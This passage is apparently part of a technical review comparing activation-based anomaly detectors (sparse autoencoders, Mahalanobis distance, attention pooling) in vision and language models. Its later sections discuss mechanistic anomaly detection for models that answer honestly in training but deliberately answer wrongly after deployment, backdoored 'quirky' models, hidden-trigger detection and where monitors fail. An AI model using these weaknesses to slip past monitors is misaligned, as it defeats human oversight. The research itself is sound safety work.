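Logit energy was by far the worst score on the vision transformer but easily beat Mahalanobis on the ResNet-50, so an operator who chose a detector from one model's results could do badly with the other. Performance also depends on how the model was trained. On the species photographs, logit energy had an AUROC of 0.793 with this transformer, but 0.987 in the test by Wang and colleagues, who used a transformer of the same design pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

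On the transformer, the SAE method's lead over Mahalanobis came mostly from images that look little like ordinary photographs. It led by 0.048 to 0.060 on textures, handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and medical images from COVID-19 patients. On the four sets of more ordinary photographs, its lead was at most 0.013. On the ResNet-50, logit energy beat the SAE method on three of those four sets.

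Some of the advantage came from using several layers, since adding earlier layers to the final one raised the SAE method's AUROC on every dataset. Textures were easiest to detect before the final layer, as were the corrupted photographs described earlier. The final layer was best for NINCO, which contains objects from outside the ImageNet classes, and for ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes as paintings, toys and other renditions. The rule that changes of appearance show up in early layers and new classes in late ones therefore has exceptions in both directions. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also notes that the useful layers may depend on the type of shift, and proposes combining layers instead of choosing one.

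The nearest-neighbour score gained even more from extra layers than the SAE method did, but it still performed worse. Extra layers do not help every detector. A relative version of Mahalanobis, which subtracts the distance to the overall mean from the distance to the nearest class, sometimes got worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on BiT, adding lower layers to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance reduced its average AUROC from 0.866 to 0.56. These results are a reason to test any combination of layers before relying on it. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) selects intermediate layers using entropy and combines their outputs.

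### What is left for autoencoders to add

An elaborate detector may help less when the underlying model is better. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) studied this in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, using 59 pairings of a frozen model with a detection task. Their simple detector, the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean, needs no class labels.

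ReSCOPED, the more elaborate score, trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from activations. It uses this model to estimate how steeply the density of reference activations changes around a new activation and how sharply the density curves there. It then takes the ratio of these two estimates and scores how unusual it is compared with the ratios for reference activations.

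With 200 ImageNet classes as the reference data, Barkley and colleagues tested three sizes of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. Averaged over two difficult shifted sets, the AUROCs were as follows:

| DINOv3 size | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.093 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.037 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.005 |

One detector was ahead at first, then the other, and then the two were almost level. Moving from the small model to the large one improved Mahalanobis by 0.180, far more than switching detectors did at any size.

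The language results were similar. With film reviews as the reference data and text from other sources as the shifted data, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 0.939 on the smallest Qwen3 model and ReSCOPED had 0.764. On a model with four billion parameters, Mahalanobis had 0.951 and ReSCOPED had 0.949, so the larger model mainly helped ReSCOPED, the more elaborate detector, to catch up. A newer model does not guarantee a better score on every task, since Mahalanobis had reached 0.965 on BERT, a much older and smaller language model.

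Neither detector is an autoencoder, and Barkley and colleagues say that other kinds of detector still need testing. None of the comparisons in this section tests a non-linear autoencoder's error on activations against the Mahalanobis distance on the same activations. ViM uses PCA, READ rebuilds pixels, RangeAD was compared with a separate model, and Karmacharya and colleagues discard the decoder. The nearest evidence is the table of six classifiers, where the linear version of an autoencoder usually did slightly worse than the Mahalanobis distance. That makes it hard to recommend an autoencoder as the only detector for a strong image model, when a mean and a covariance matrix may do as well.

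A non-linear autoencoder is easier to justify when the reference activations lie on a curve. In the earlier circle example, it detects the centre, where the Mahalanobis distance is zero. The nearest-neighbour score would also detect the centre, so the autoencoder's advantage there is that it doesn't need to store and search the reference set.

Reconstruction error can also show where an anomaly is, as it did for factory defects. *SubspaceAD* (2026) does this with only a few normal images, by applying PCA to their patch activations from a frozen DINOv2 model. A distance computed for each patch could also locate anomalies, but PCA needs only a small set of directions and no stored examples.

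Sparse autoencoders may also help an operator interpret an alarm. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe each SAE feature from the 25 reference images that activated it most strongly. They then checked whether the descriptions of an image's most active features matched its content, using 200 normal images and 200 from each of two kinds of shift. The descriptions matched normal images more often than shifted ones, and the difference was larger in later layers. A mismatch in a late layer may result from a change earlier in the network, so it does not locate the cause.

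## Do sparse autoencoders register unfamiliar text inside language models?

Suresh and colleagues compared a score from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the Mahalanobis distance inside a small language model. The model's training data contained no typos, so text with typos was certain to be unfamiliar to it. The SAE score separated this text from clean text better than the Mahalanobis distance did. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B are harder to interpret because the SAE and the model were trained on different data.

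### A model that had never seen a typo

The small model is a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. After training it on typo-free stories, Suresh and colleagues trained an SAE on each layer's activations for the same stories. According to the main text, each SAE has 4,096 possible features, although the appendix lists 2,048 for layer 6. Because of the shared training data, any text that was new to the model was also new to the SAEs.

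To create a shift, the researchers chose a fraction of the words and put one typo in each. Each typo was either two swapped neighbouring letters, a letter replaced with one next to it on the keyboard, or a change in capitalization. These typos don't change a word's length, and this model reads one character at a time, so the number of tokens stayed the same. In an ordinary language model, "house" might be one token and "huose" three, so a detector could respond to the extra tokens rather than to the typo.

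The researchers first counted the distinct features active anywhere in a passage. In layer 6, this number rose almost linearly with the share of altered words and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. They used 50 passages and 50 random sets of typos at each rate, and the results hardly varied between sets. Unlike the active feature count (L0), which is for a single activation, this number can rise even when each token activates as many features as before, if the features vary more from token to token.

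### The SAE energy score

The SAE energy score combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for unusual features. With x for an activation, x̂ for its reconstruction and fᵢ for the strength of feature *i*, it is

score(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ fᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The constant s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data. In the second term, pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature *i* was active, and the logarithm sets the feature's weight:

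| Share of training examples with the feature active | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | −2.2 |

The weight can be interpreted as the extra code length needed to record a feature as active rather than inactive. In the shortest code for recording which features are active, treating them as independent, an active feature has length −log p and an inactive one −log(1 − p). The weight is negative for a feature that is active more than half the time, because recording it as active takes a shorter code.

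Unlike this code, the formula multiplies each weight by the feature's strength. Suppose an activation has 1.5 times the median error, a feature from the 0.1% row with strength 1, and one from the 10% row with strength 2. Its score is 1.5 + 6.9 + 4.4 = 12.8. A strong common feature can offset a rare one. If a feature from the 90% row is also active with strength 3, the score drops to 6.2.

The two terms also seem to differ greatly in size. The first term has a median of 1 on the training data, while clean stories had a mean score of 527.9. Unless a few very large errors or unreported scaling inflated the first term, nearly all of the score must come from the second. Suresh and colleagues write that their scaling makes the two terms comparable, but the formula does not guarantee this. They report that the reconstruction error also rose with the typos, but they give no AUROC for either term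 alone, so we can't tell how well the error would have detected typos by itself.

### How well the score detected typos

The mean score in layer 6 rose from 527.9 on clean passages to 568.7, or about 8%, when half the words had typos. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of clean text. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Score | 20% of words altered | 80% of words altered |
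|---|---|---|
| SAE energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The SAE energy score outperformed the Mahalanobis distance by 0.053 on the subtler shift and by 0.017 on the obvious one, where there was little room for improvement.

At the 20% rate, the SAE energy score's correlations with entropy and with the Mahalanobis distance were both below 0.09 in absolute value. Suresh and colleagues cite this as evidence that their score captures something distinct. But at the 80% rate, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.66, so the scores are not independent in general. The low correlations at 20% would be a reason to try combining scores, as ViM does for images, but the researchers did not test this.

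They also tried fixed thresholds on passages with 80% of the words altered. A threshold two standard deviations above the clean mean passed 97.7% of clean passages and flagged 99.8% of altered ones. At three standard deviations, it passed 99.8% of clean passages but flagged only 88.6% of altered ones. Passages with 20% of the words altered would be much harder to detect. If clean and altered scores followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROC of 0.815 at that rate would mean the lower threshold flagged only about 23% of altered passages.

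The choice of layer made little difference at the 80% rate. Using a separate threshold for each layer, the researchers found that pairs of layers agreed closely on whether a passage was altered. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.866 and 0.984. But detectors that are nearly always right must agree with each other, so this result does not show that the layer is unimportant for subtler shifts. The scores also barely changed when the researchers retrained the SAEs from three other random starting points, even though such SAEs learn different individual features.

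The score varied with style as well as spelling. Its mean was 600.4 on Shakespeare and 558.0 on more modern poetry. By this measure, the poetry was closer to the training stories than those same stories were with typos in half their words.

### Typos and speech transcripts in Llama

Suresh and colleagues used a ready-made SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The mean score was 771.8 on clean stories and 858.9 on the same stories with 80% of the words altered. The scores for the two groups overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues think this is because Llama's much larger training set made typos more familiar to it.

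They also added typos to multiple-choice exam questions. As the share of altered words rose, Llama answered less accurately and its SAE had more active features. On a version of the exam designed to exclude questions in models' training data, the number of active features rose by up to 10.2% when 75% of the words had typos. The number of tokens may confound this result. Llama processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typo can split a familiar token into several. A passage with more tokens has more chances to activate different features.

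The test on speech transcripts measured the accuracy of answers rather than detection. Llama answered questions about passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. The researchers trained small additions to the model to move its SAE features on these transcripts closer to their average on the clean passages. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts, but also from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean passages. The gap shrank by only about one percentage point, so most of the gain was probably not specific to transcription errors.

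In another test, prompts that defeated Llama's refusals activated more features on average than prompts that Llama refused.

### New to the model, or only to the SAE?

Because the Llama SAE was trained only on chatbot conversations, a high score could mean that a text is new to the SAE but familiar to the model. If the text is new to the model, training on it should help the model more than training on familiar text would.

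Suresh and colleagues ran such an experiment, although their aim was to choose useful training examples. They sorted passages with typos into ten equal groups by score and trained a copy of the small model on each group. At the 80% typo rate, the best group by SAE energy score gave a final loss 3.2% below that of the lowest-scoring group. The gap was 1.9% when they sorted by Mahalanobis distance and 0.3% when they sorted by entropy. High scores therefore did identify text that the small model could learn more from. With Llama, higher-scoring text gave only slight gains. The researchers' explanation is that Llama had probably seen many typos in training, which supports the view that its high scores partly reflect what is new to the SAE.

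Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tested SAEs outside their training domain. They trained one on activations from Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight language model, using educational web text. They then measured how much of the activations' variance it reproduced on other kinds of text:

| Text | Share of variance reproduced | Active features per token |
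|---|---|---|
| Educational web text | 0.719 | 50 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 56 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 47 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 57 |

The share that the SAE failed to reproduce nearly doubled on Russian, from 0.281 to 0.545. On chemistry, the error rose while the number of active features fell, so a detector based on the count would have rated chemistry more normal than web text. This SAE had an L1 penalty, like those Suresh and colleagues used, but its training also limited the number of active features, so their score might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to monitor the error separately rather than rely on a sum that the feature term may dominate.

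When the SAE's reconstructions replaced Qwen's real activations, the reported cross-entropy was 0.935 on chemistry and 2.385 on web text. Koriagin and colleagues describe these figures as changes in loss, but their size suggests that they are the loss itself. If so, Qwen predicted the chemistry text better than the web text, even though the SAE reconstructed the chemistry activations less accurately.

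The results also depend on which SAE the operator uses. A public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 0.672 of the variance on web text and 0.657 on Russian, so this measure would hardly have distinguished Russian from web text. The share fell to 0.551 on chemistry. The underlying models also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE.

Koriagin and colleagues then trained a small second SAE, with 1,024 features, to reconstruct the first one's errors on a chosen domain. Adding its output raised the share of variance reproduced from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian and from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry. The share on web text changed by at most 0.002. An operator could use this method to make a new domain count as normal. Retraining the whole SAE on the United Nations debates was much worse for this purpose, because it reduced the share on web text from 0.719 to 0.515.

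### Can an SAE detect something it has no feature for?

An SAE has no dedicated feature for something absent from its training data, so it seems a poor tool for finding new things. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) cites Kissane and colleagues, who found features for a model's refusals in SAEs trained on chat data but not in SAEs trained on general text.

A missing feature is usually expected to raise the reconstruction error, because it leaves part of the activation unexplained. The results for Russian and chemistry support this. But the error may not rise if the SAE can rebuild the new pattern from features it already has, which may be possible when the SAE has no hard limit on active features. The second term of the SAE energy score can still detect the pattern if some of those features are rare, but both terms could miss a new combination of common features.

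Existing features may also be unreliable on new text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined features related to whether a model can answer a question and found mixed results outside the data used to select them.

Even when the error rises, the increase has to stand out from the errors on ordinary text. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied those errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from a large text collection. They fitted a weighted sum of each activation's numbers to predict its squared reconstruction error. This explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error, depending on the model, layer and SAE. The model's loss and the number of active features were much worse predictors, especially at later layers, so a token that the SAE reconstructs badly is not necessarily one that the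 model predicts badly.

These errors vary predictably on ordinary text, so a high error may be normal for a particular kind of token. A detector could correct for this by subtracting the predicted error from the actual one and treating only the excess as anomalous. Engels and colleagues did not test this on shifted text, where their prediction might also fail.

They also tried to predict the whole error vector, including its direction, from the activation. A linear function explained between 15% and 72% of it. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error, and argue that features the SAE has not yet learned lie mainly in the linear part. New SAEs trained on the two parts left 54% of the variance unexplained for linear error and 59% for nonlinear error.

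In middle layers, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the total number of SAE features increased, provided that the number active per token stayed the same. A larger SAE might therefore remove some of the error due to missing features but leave the nonlinear error. Larger SAEs also had their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so on ordinary text, a larger SAE would lower the errors without much changing how tokens rank by error.

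Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens of each text because earlier work had found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. In monitoring, a short prompt may have a low average error only because all of its tokens are early. To account for this, an operator could compare each token's error with reference errors at similar positions.

### Following features from layer to layer

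An operator may not need to know what a model saw in training. A company whose chatbot answers banking questions could use banking questions as its reference data for normal input. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built a detector for this purpose in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, using ready-made SAEs for Gemma 2.

For each layer, the method averages the SAE features over a text's tokens, drops features that are common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest. It then counts how often feature *i* in one layer occurs with feature *j* in the next layer across the reference texts. After a small adjustment for pairs that never occurred, these counts give a probability p(j | i). A text's anomaly score is the average of −log p(j | i) over all pairs of its kept features in neighbouring layers.

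Each text has ten features in the next layer, so the highest probability for a pair is about 0.1, which contributes 2.3 before averaging. If *j* accompanies *i* in only one text in a thousand, the probability is about 0.0001 and the contribution is 9.2. A text can therefore score high when its features are all familiar but occur in unusual sequences. In a simpler version of the method, checking for familiar features one layer at a time gave an average AUROC of 0.845, and checking pairs across two layers gave 0.916.

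Shaheen and Mendelson compared their detector with a likelihood ratio, which uses the probabilities that two models assign to a text. One is the original language model and the other is a copy fine-tuned on the reference texts. These are some of the AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B:

| Reference text | Shifted text | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film-review excerpts | 0.978 | 0.999 |
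| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| One news topic | Three other news topics | 0.920 | 0.765 |
| 150 kinds of user request | Unsupported requests | 0.739 | 0.866 |

The figures for news are averages over four topics. Feature transitions separated news topics better than the likelihood ratio did, but the likelihood ratio was better when the two collections differed in both style and subject. Some of the detector's mistakes on news were reasonable. For example, with business news as the reference, it did not flag a story about a computer company's quarterly loss that was labeled science and technology in the dataset.

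The weak result on user requests may come from the variety of the reference data, which covers 150 kinds of request on many subjects. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the SAE's features are too coarse to tell such specific requests apart. The larger Gemma 2 9B reached 0.836 on this test but did worse than the 2B model on every news topic.

Shaheen and Mendelson also tried a version without SAEs, which kept the 32 largest numbers in each raw activation. It averaged an AUROC of 0.753 on the news topics, compared with 0.912 for SAE features with the same kind of sequence model. Keeping only the largest numbers discards most of an activation, so this comparison does not show that SAEs are necessary. A Mahalanobis distance on the full activations would have been a stronger baseline.

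### Averaging tokens can hide an anomaly

Shaheen and Mendelson average over tokens, as Suresh and colleagues do. *AP-OOD* shows how averaging can fail. Suppose every normal text has two tokens, with activations (1,1) and (−1,−1), and a shifted text has two tokens with activations (−1,1) and (1,−1). The activations average to (0,0) in both texts, so a detector that uses only the average cannot distinguish them.

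Attention pooling instead gives more weight to tokens whose activations point in a learned direction w. It weights each token's activation z in proportion to exp(β w·z), then takes the weighted average of w·z. With w = (1,1) and β = 1, the normal text's tokens have w·z values of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so the average is 1.93. Both of the shifted text's tokens have a value of 0, so its average is 0, which distinguishes it from the normal text. The full method learns many directions from reference texts and adds up the squared differences from the reference values. It reduces to the Mahalanobis distance of the plain average when β is zero and there are as many directions as activation dimensions.

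The researchers tested the method on a summarization model trained on BBC news, using other news sources, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as shifted text. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal texts, the method also accepted an average of 4.7% of shifted texts, compared with 27.8% for the best competing method and 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance. Most of the improvement came from the hardest case, CNN and Daily Mail articles, where attention pooling had an AUROC of 0.975 and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.690.

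Shifted texts were much harder to detect in English-to-French translation. Attention pooling still let through 70.4% of them on average, compared with 77.1% for the next-best method, which used the model's loss on its own translation. That loss did relatively well in translation but poorly in summarization, where its average AUROC was 0.638. The researchers attribute the poor result to the many acceptable summaries an article can have, which can leave a model uncertain about the wording even when the article is familiar.

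They also tested Pythia-160M, a small general-purpose language model, but note that larger models go through several stages of training, so it is unclear which data should count as normal.

### Detecting unfamiliar prompts without the model's activations

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) defined normal as safe use. They collected about 40,000 harmless prompts and used three embedding models to turn each one into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The detector checks where a new prompt's vectors lie relative to those of the harmless prompts, for example whether the new prompt falls within the neighbourhood of any of them. Some of these measurements also depend on the other new prompts in the batch, so the same prompt can score differently in a different batch.

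On six collections of toxic or hateful text, one version had AUROCs between 0.963 and 0.994. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive texts in one collection, it flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts. Among the competing methods, a commercial moderation service flagged the fewest harmless prompts, at 51.7%.

But the harmless test prompts came from the same sources as the reference data, while the toxic texts came from other collections, including social-media posts. The detector may therefore have responded partly to the difference between an instruction and a social-media post. Its AUROC was much lower on BeaverTails (0.608) and XSTest (0.580), two collections of prompts for testing chatbots' safety. DuoGuard, a classifier trained to recognize harmful text, reached 0.853 and 0.842 on the same prompts.

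The same question arises for other languages. The detector's reference prompts were in English, but it had AUROCs between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic text in 14 languages. If the harmless test prompts were also in English, as the general procedure implies, this result does not rule out that the detector would also flag a harmless question in Japanese.

A simpler detector may do nearly as well on some of these tests. Ganguly and colleagues found that a plain Mahalanobis distance between embeddings distinguished 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.944.

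Since the embedding models are separate from the chatbot, an operator can use this detector without access to the chatbot's activations. But the detector cannot show whether the chatbot processes a prompt unusually, because a prompt gets the same score whichever chatbot receives it.

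## Can activation scores reveal that a model is behaving differently?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging cases where a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, even when the input looks ordinary. Activation scores are a natural candidate for this task because a different internal process should produce different activations. In the main experiment on language models, they worked almost perfectly on arithmetic but unreliably on other tasks. It is also unclear whether they detected the unusual process or only the cue that triggered it.

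### A diamond in a vault

Paul Christiano described the aim in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022 by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict the same pictures, with the diamond in view, either because the diamond will stay in the vault or because a thief will swap it for a fake or tamper with the cameras.

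Suppose that throughout the reference data, the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. This is the normal reason for the prediction, and the detector has to check whether it also applies to a new input. Christiano states the problem for any function f that combines a model with a property of its output, such as how likely the diamond is to appear safe. On the reference data, f varies around its mean, E[f]. For a new input x*, the detector has to work out how much of the difference

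f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in the reference data. If the mean is 0.6 and the new value is 1.0, it has to divide the difference of 0.4 between familiar mechanisms and new ones.

An ordinary anomaly score doesn't try to separate unusual inputs from unusual processing. ARC points out that a model might process an outlier normally or an innocuous input abnormally. ARC was especially interested in a model that answers honestly during training for strategic reasons, then deliberately gives wrong answers after deployment. The inputs might look ordinary when this change happens.

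ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" for a large network's behaviour, and developing one was a major part of its research. It also recognised that a working detector could raise false alarms about good behaviour. If nobody tries to rob the vault in the reference data, a clever defence against a robber is a new reason for the diamond to stay in view, so the detector may treat it like camera tampering. One possible remedy is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the diamond's safety explains both readings, whereas a thief has to fake each one separately.

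### Alice and Bob

To test a detector, researchers need a model that they know has two ways of answering. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on questions that each mention a person's name. The models learned to answer correctly for Alice and similar names, but to follow a faulty rule for Bob and similar names. On addition problems, for example, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Other subjects included city populations, the sentiment of a text, and natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

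The researchers fitted each detector on "trusted" reference data, which contained only correct answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names. They tested it on the hardest quarter, with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. A good detector would accept a hard question with an Alice-like name and flag one with a Bob-like name. The test names were new to the detector, but the language model had learned all of them during fine-tuning.

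In the online setting, the detector had only the trusted data and scored each test prompt separately. This corresponds to catching unusual behaviour the first time it happens. In the offline setting, the detector could also use all the test prompts, without labels marking which were normal.

### Arithmetic and everything else

Johnston and colleagues tried several online scores on Llama. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the reference data around a new activation with the density around its nearest neighbours. They also used SAEs trained on Llama before fine-tuning to count the features that were active on a test prompt but had never been active on the trusted data. They call this count "L0", although L0 usually means the number of all active features.

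The overall averages below are theirs. The other two columns average the AUROCs they list for each task:

| Online score on Llama 3.1 8B | Five arithmetic tasks | Five other tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.489 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.967 | 0.556 | 0.762 |
| Count of new SAE features | 0.997 | 0.477 | 0.737 |

The Mahalanobis distance detector averaged 0.741 across all tasks, but that average combines almost perfect results on arithmetic with results no better than chance on the rest.

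On three of the five other tasks, the detectors had no unusual behaviour to find, which may explain part of their failure. Johnston and colleagues report that Llama did not learn to answer differently for the two kinds of name on NLI, science questions or the hemispheres of cities. The paper describes excluding such cases, but the published averages match the means over all ten tasks. Without those three tasks, the average for the Mahalanobis distance would be 0.857. The clearest failures are the two remaining tasks, population and sentiment, where Llama did learn Bob's rule but the AUROCs were only 0.491 and 0.541.

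The researchers used only the SAE's features. They did not test reconstruction error, the main score in the earlier sections, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about it.

The SAE count seems to have added little to the Mahalanobis distance. The two detectors' results had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so they succeeded and failed on the same tasks. They may still have disagreed about individual prompts, since any two detectors that score near 1 on arithmetic and near 0.5 elsewhere will correlate highly across tasks. But the SAE count did not succeed on any task where the Mahalanobis distance failed.

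### Probes that predict the model's own answer

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of one layer. It can learn to predict the model's own answer, so training it requires no ground-truth labels. If the model later computes its answer differently, the probe's prediction may no longer match that answer.

EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind these experiments, used this idea in its first work on Alice and Bob in 2023. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's output on Alice's easy questions. Looking for unusual patterns in the probes' predictions gave an average AUROC of 0.95. The method did much worse when they used more than one name of each kind.

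Johnston and colleagues used the probes differently. They estimated how much a probe's output would change if they intervened in earlier layers, and looked for unusual patterns in these effects. The estimates came from attribution patching. Let *o* be the output of an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and let ō be its average output. With S for the quantity of interest, the effect of replacing *o* with ō is approximately

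effect ≈ (ō − o) · ∂S/∂o

The derivative ∂S/∂o measures how sensitive S is to each number in the head's output. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the heads, so the researchers did not have to rerun the model for each head. S can be either the probe's output or the difference between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No".

On Mistral, the probe version had the highest online average in the paper, 0.852, compared with 0.846 for the local outlier factor on plain activations. But the first average covers ten tasks and the second only nine, because the paper lists no activation result for squaring. On the nine shared tasks, the probe version averages 0.838, which is lower than the plain-activation result. On Llama, the probe version averaged 0.737, slightly below the Mahalanobis distance.

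The results are relevant to the broader idea of using a head that predicts the model's answer, but they do not measure how well head loss would work, because neither version computes the probe's loss.

Attribution methods helped on some tasks. For NLI on Mistral, EleutherAI found that the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.568 on activations and 0.908 on estimated effects. For sentiment on Llama, the probe version reached 0.741, while the Mahalanobis distance on activations reached 0.541. However, an operator would need to know in advance which method suits each task, and joining the two sets of numbers did not raise the average. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that no attribution method consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

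### Scoring the whole batch

Access to the unlabelled test prompts helped more. The best offline method, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction. It then finds the directions in which the test data have a variance above 1. The score is a compromise between the Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the direction with the most extra variance.

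On Mistral, this raised the average AUROC to 0.936, from 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance. Most of the gain came from sentiment, which rose from 0.687 to 0.975, and NLI, which rose from 0.568 to 0.814. On Llama, the average rose from 0.741 to 0.791, and about half of that gain came from sentiment.

The method works best when unusual cases are common and resemble each other. Suppose Bob's prompts lie 4 standard deviations from Alice's in some direction. If they make up a share *q* of the batch, they add a variance of 16*q*(1 − *q*) in that direction. At *q* = 0.5 the extra variance is 4, which is easy to detect against the reference variance of 1. At *q* = 0.001 it is only 0.016. Johnston and colleagues note that unusual cases were not rare in their data, and Bob has only one faulty rule per task. The benefit is likely to be smaller for an operator looking for a rare failure or for many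 different ones.

### What the detectors may have picked up

In the original experiment, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every unusual one the name Bob, so a detector could do well just by flagging prompts without "Alice". When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the Mahalanobis distance did the same or worse on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many of them. This suggests that the name accounted for part of the earlier success.

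The extra names reduce this problem but may not remove it. To answer as trained, the model has to classify each name as Alice-like or Bob-like, and a detector could pick up that classification instead of the faulty reasoning that follows. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.750 on questions where both characters give the same answer and 0.712 where the answers differ. This is consistent with detecting names, but a detector of unusual reasoning should also work when the answers agree.

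EleutherAI raised the related possibility that the model might compute both answers for every prompt and choose between them at the end. The activations would then be much the same for Alice and Bob until the choice. The researchers swapped activations between otherwise identical Alice and Bob prompts and found that a connection between Mistral's last two layers played a large part in the switch on several tasks. This test requires known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it cannot serve as a detector.

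How well the detectors worked depended closely on how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in activation space. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the mean activations for each kind of prompt. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Even 0.1 is a small difference. With equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, it means that the gap between the means accounts for a fortieth of the total variance. An operator cannot compute the separation in advance, since that requires knowing which prompts are unusual.

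The labels also shifted unintentionally in two tasks. Among the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data, and over 99% were "false" in the test data. The population task had a similar reversal. A detector fitted almost entirely on "true" cases may give every test prompt a high anomaly score, whether it mentions Alice or Bob. On the science questions, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.365 on Llama, so it tended to rank normal prompts as more unusual than anomalous ones. Detection can still work despite the reversal, as on the population task, where the local outlier factor reached an AUROC of 0.987 on Mistral.

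In its second update, EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging. Llama was less "quirky" than Mistral (changing the name altered its answers less), but the researchers argued that it was still clearly quirky where detection failed. By their own measure, this is true for population and sentiment but not for the other three tasks, so only those two tasks support the argument. They also tried a normalizing flow, a network that reversibly transforms activations into a simpler distribution, but the Mahalanobis distance worked no better on the transformed activations than on the raw ones. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

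Johnston and colleagues suggested testing whether models trained on more text are generally harder to monitor. Evidence from a different task suggests that larger models may be easier to monitor. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that unsupervised detectors of harmful requests did substantially better on five models with at least 8 billion parameters than on one with 1.5 billion. However, those detectors flag unusual requests, and a model can process an unusual harmful request in its usual way.

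### Methods from 2026

Most newer experiments use backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. ARC had proposed them as a clean test because researchers can install the second mechanism themselves and know exactly when it operates.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a score related to reconstruction error. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The anomaly score is the remaining difference between the two models' activations, summed over layers. An autoencoder receives the activation it has to rebuild, but the trained model receives only the prompt, so it has to imitate the suspect model's computation. Its training included no examples of the hidden behaviour.

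One of their test models quoted Voldemort when a prompt showed an obsession with Harry Potter. With the angle between the two models' activations as the measure of difference, prompts with this trigger scored an average of 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored 3.7 above. A subtler backdoor favoured redistribution only when a prompt both claimed a link to the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts with its trigger averaged 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses averaged 3.7.

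The method is mainly for inspecting a model before use. An auditor scores a large collection of prompts and reads the highest-scoring ones for clues. A high score does not necessarily indicate a problem, because the second model may also fail to match the first on a harmless topic that the chat prompts did not cover. Haselhorst and colleagues partly controlled for this by scoring the same prompts on every suspect model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) avoids the need for suitable prompts by examining how fine-tuning changed the model's weights.

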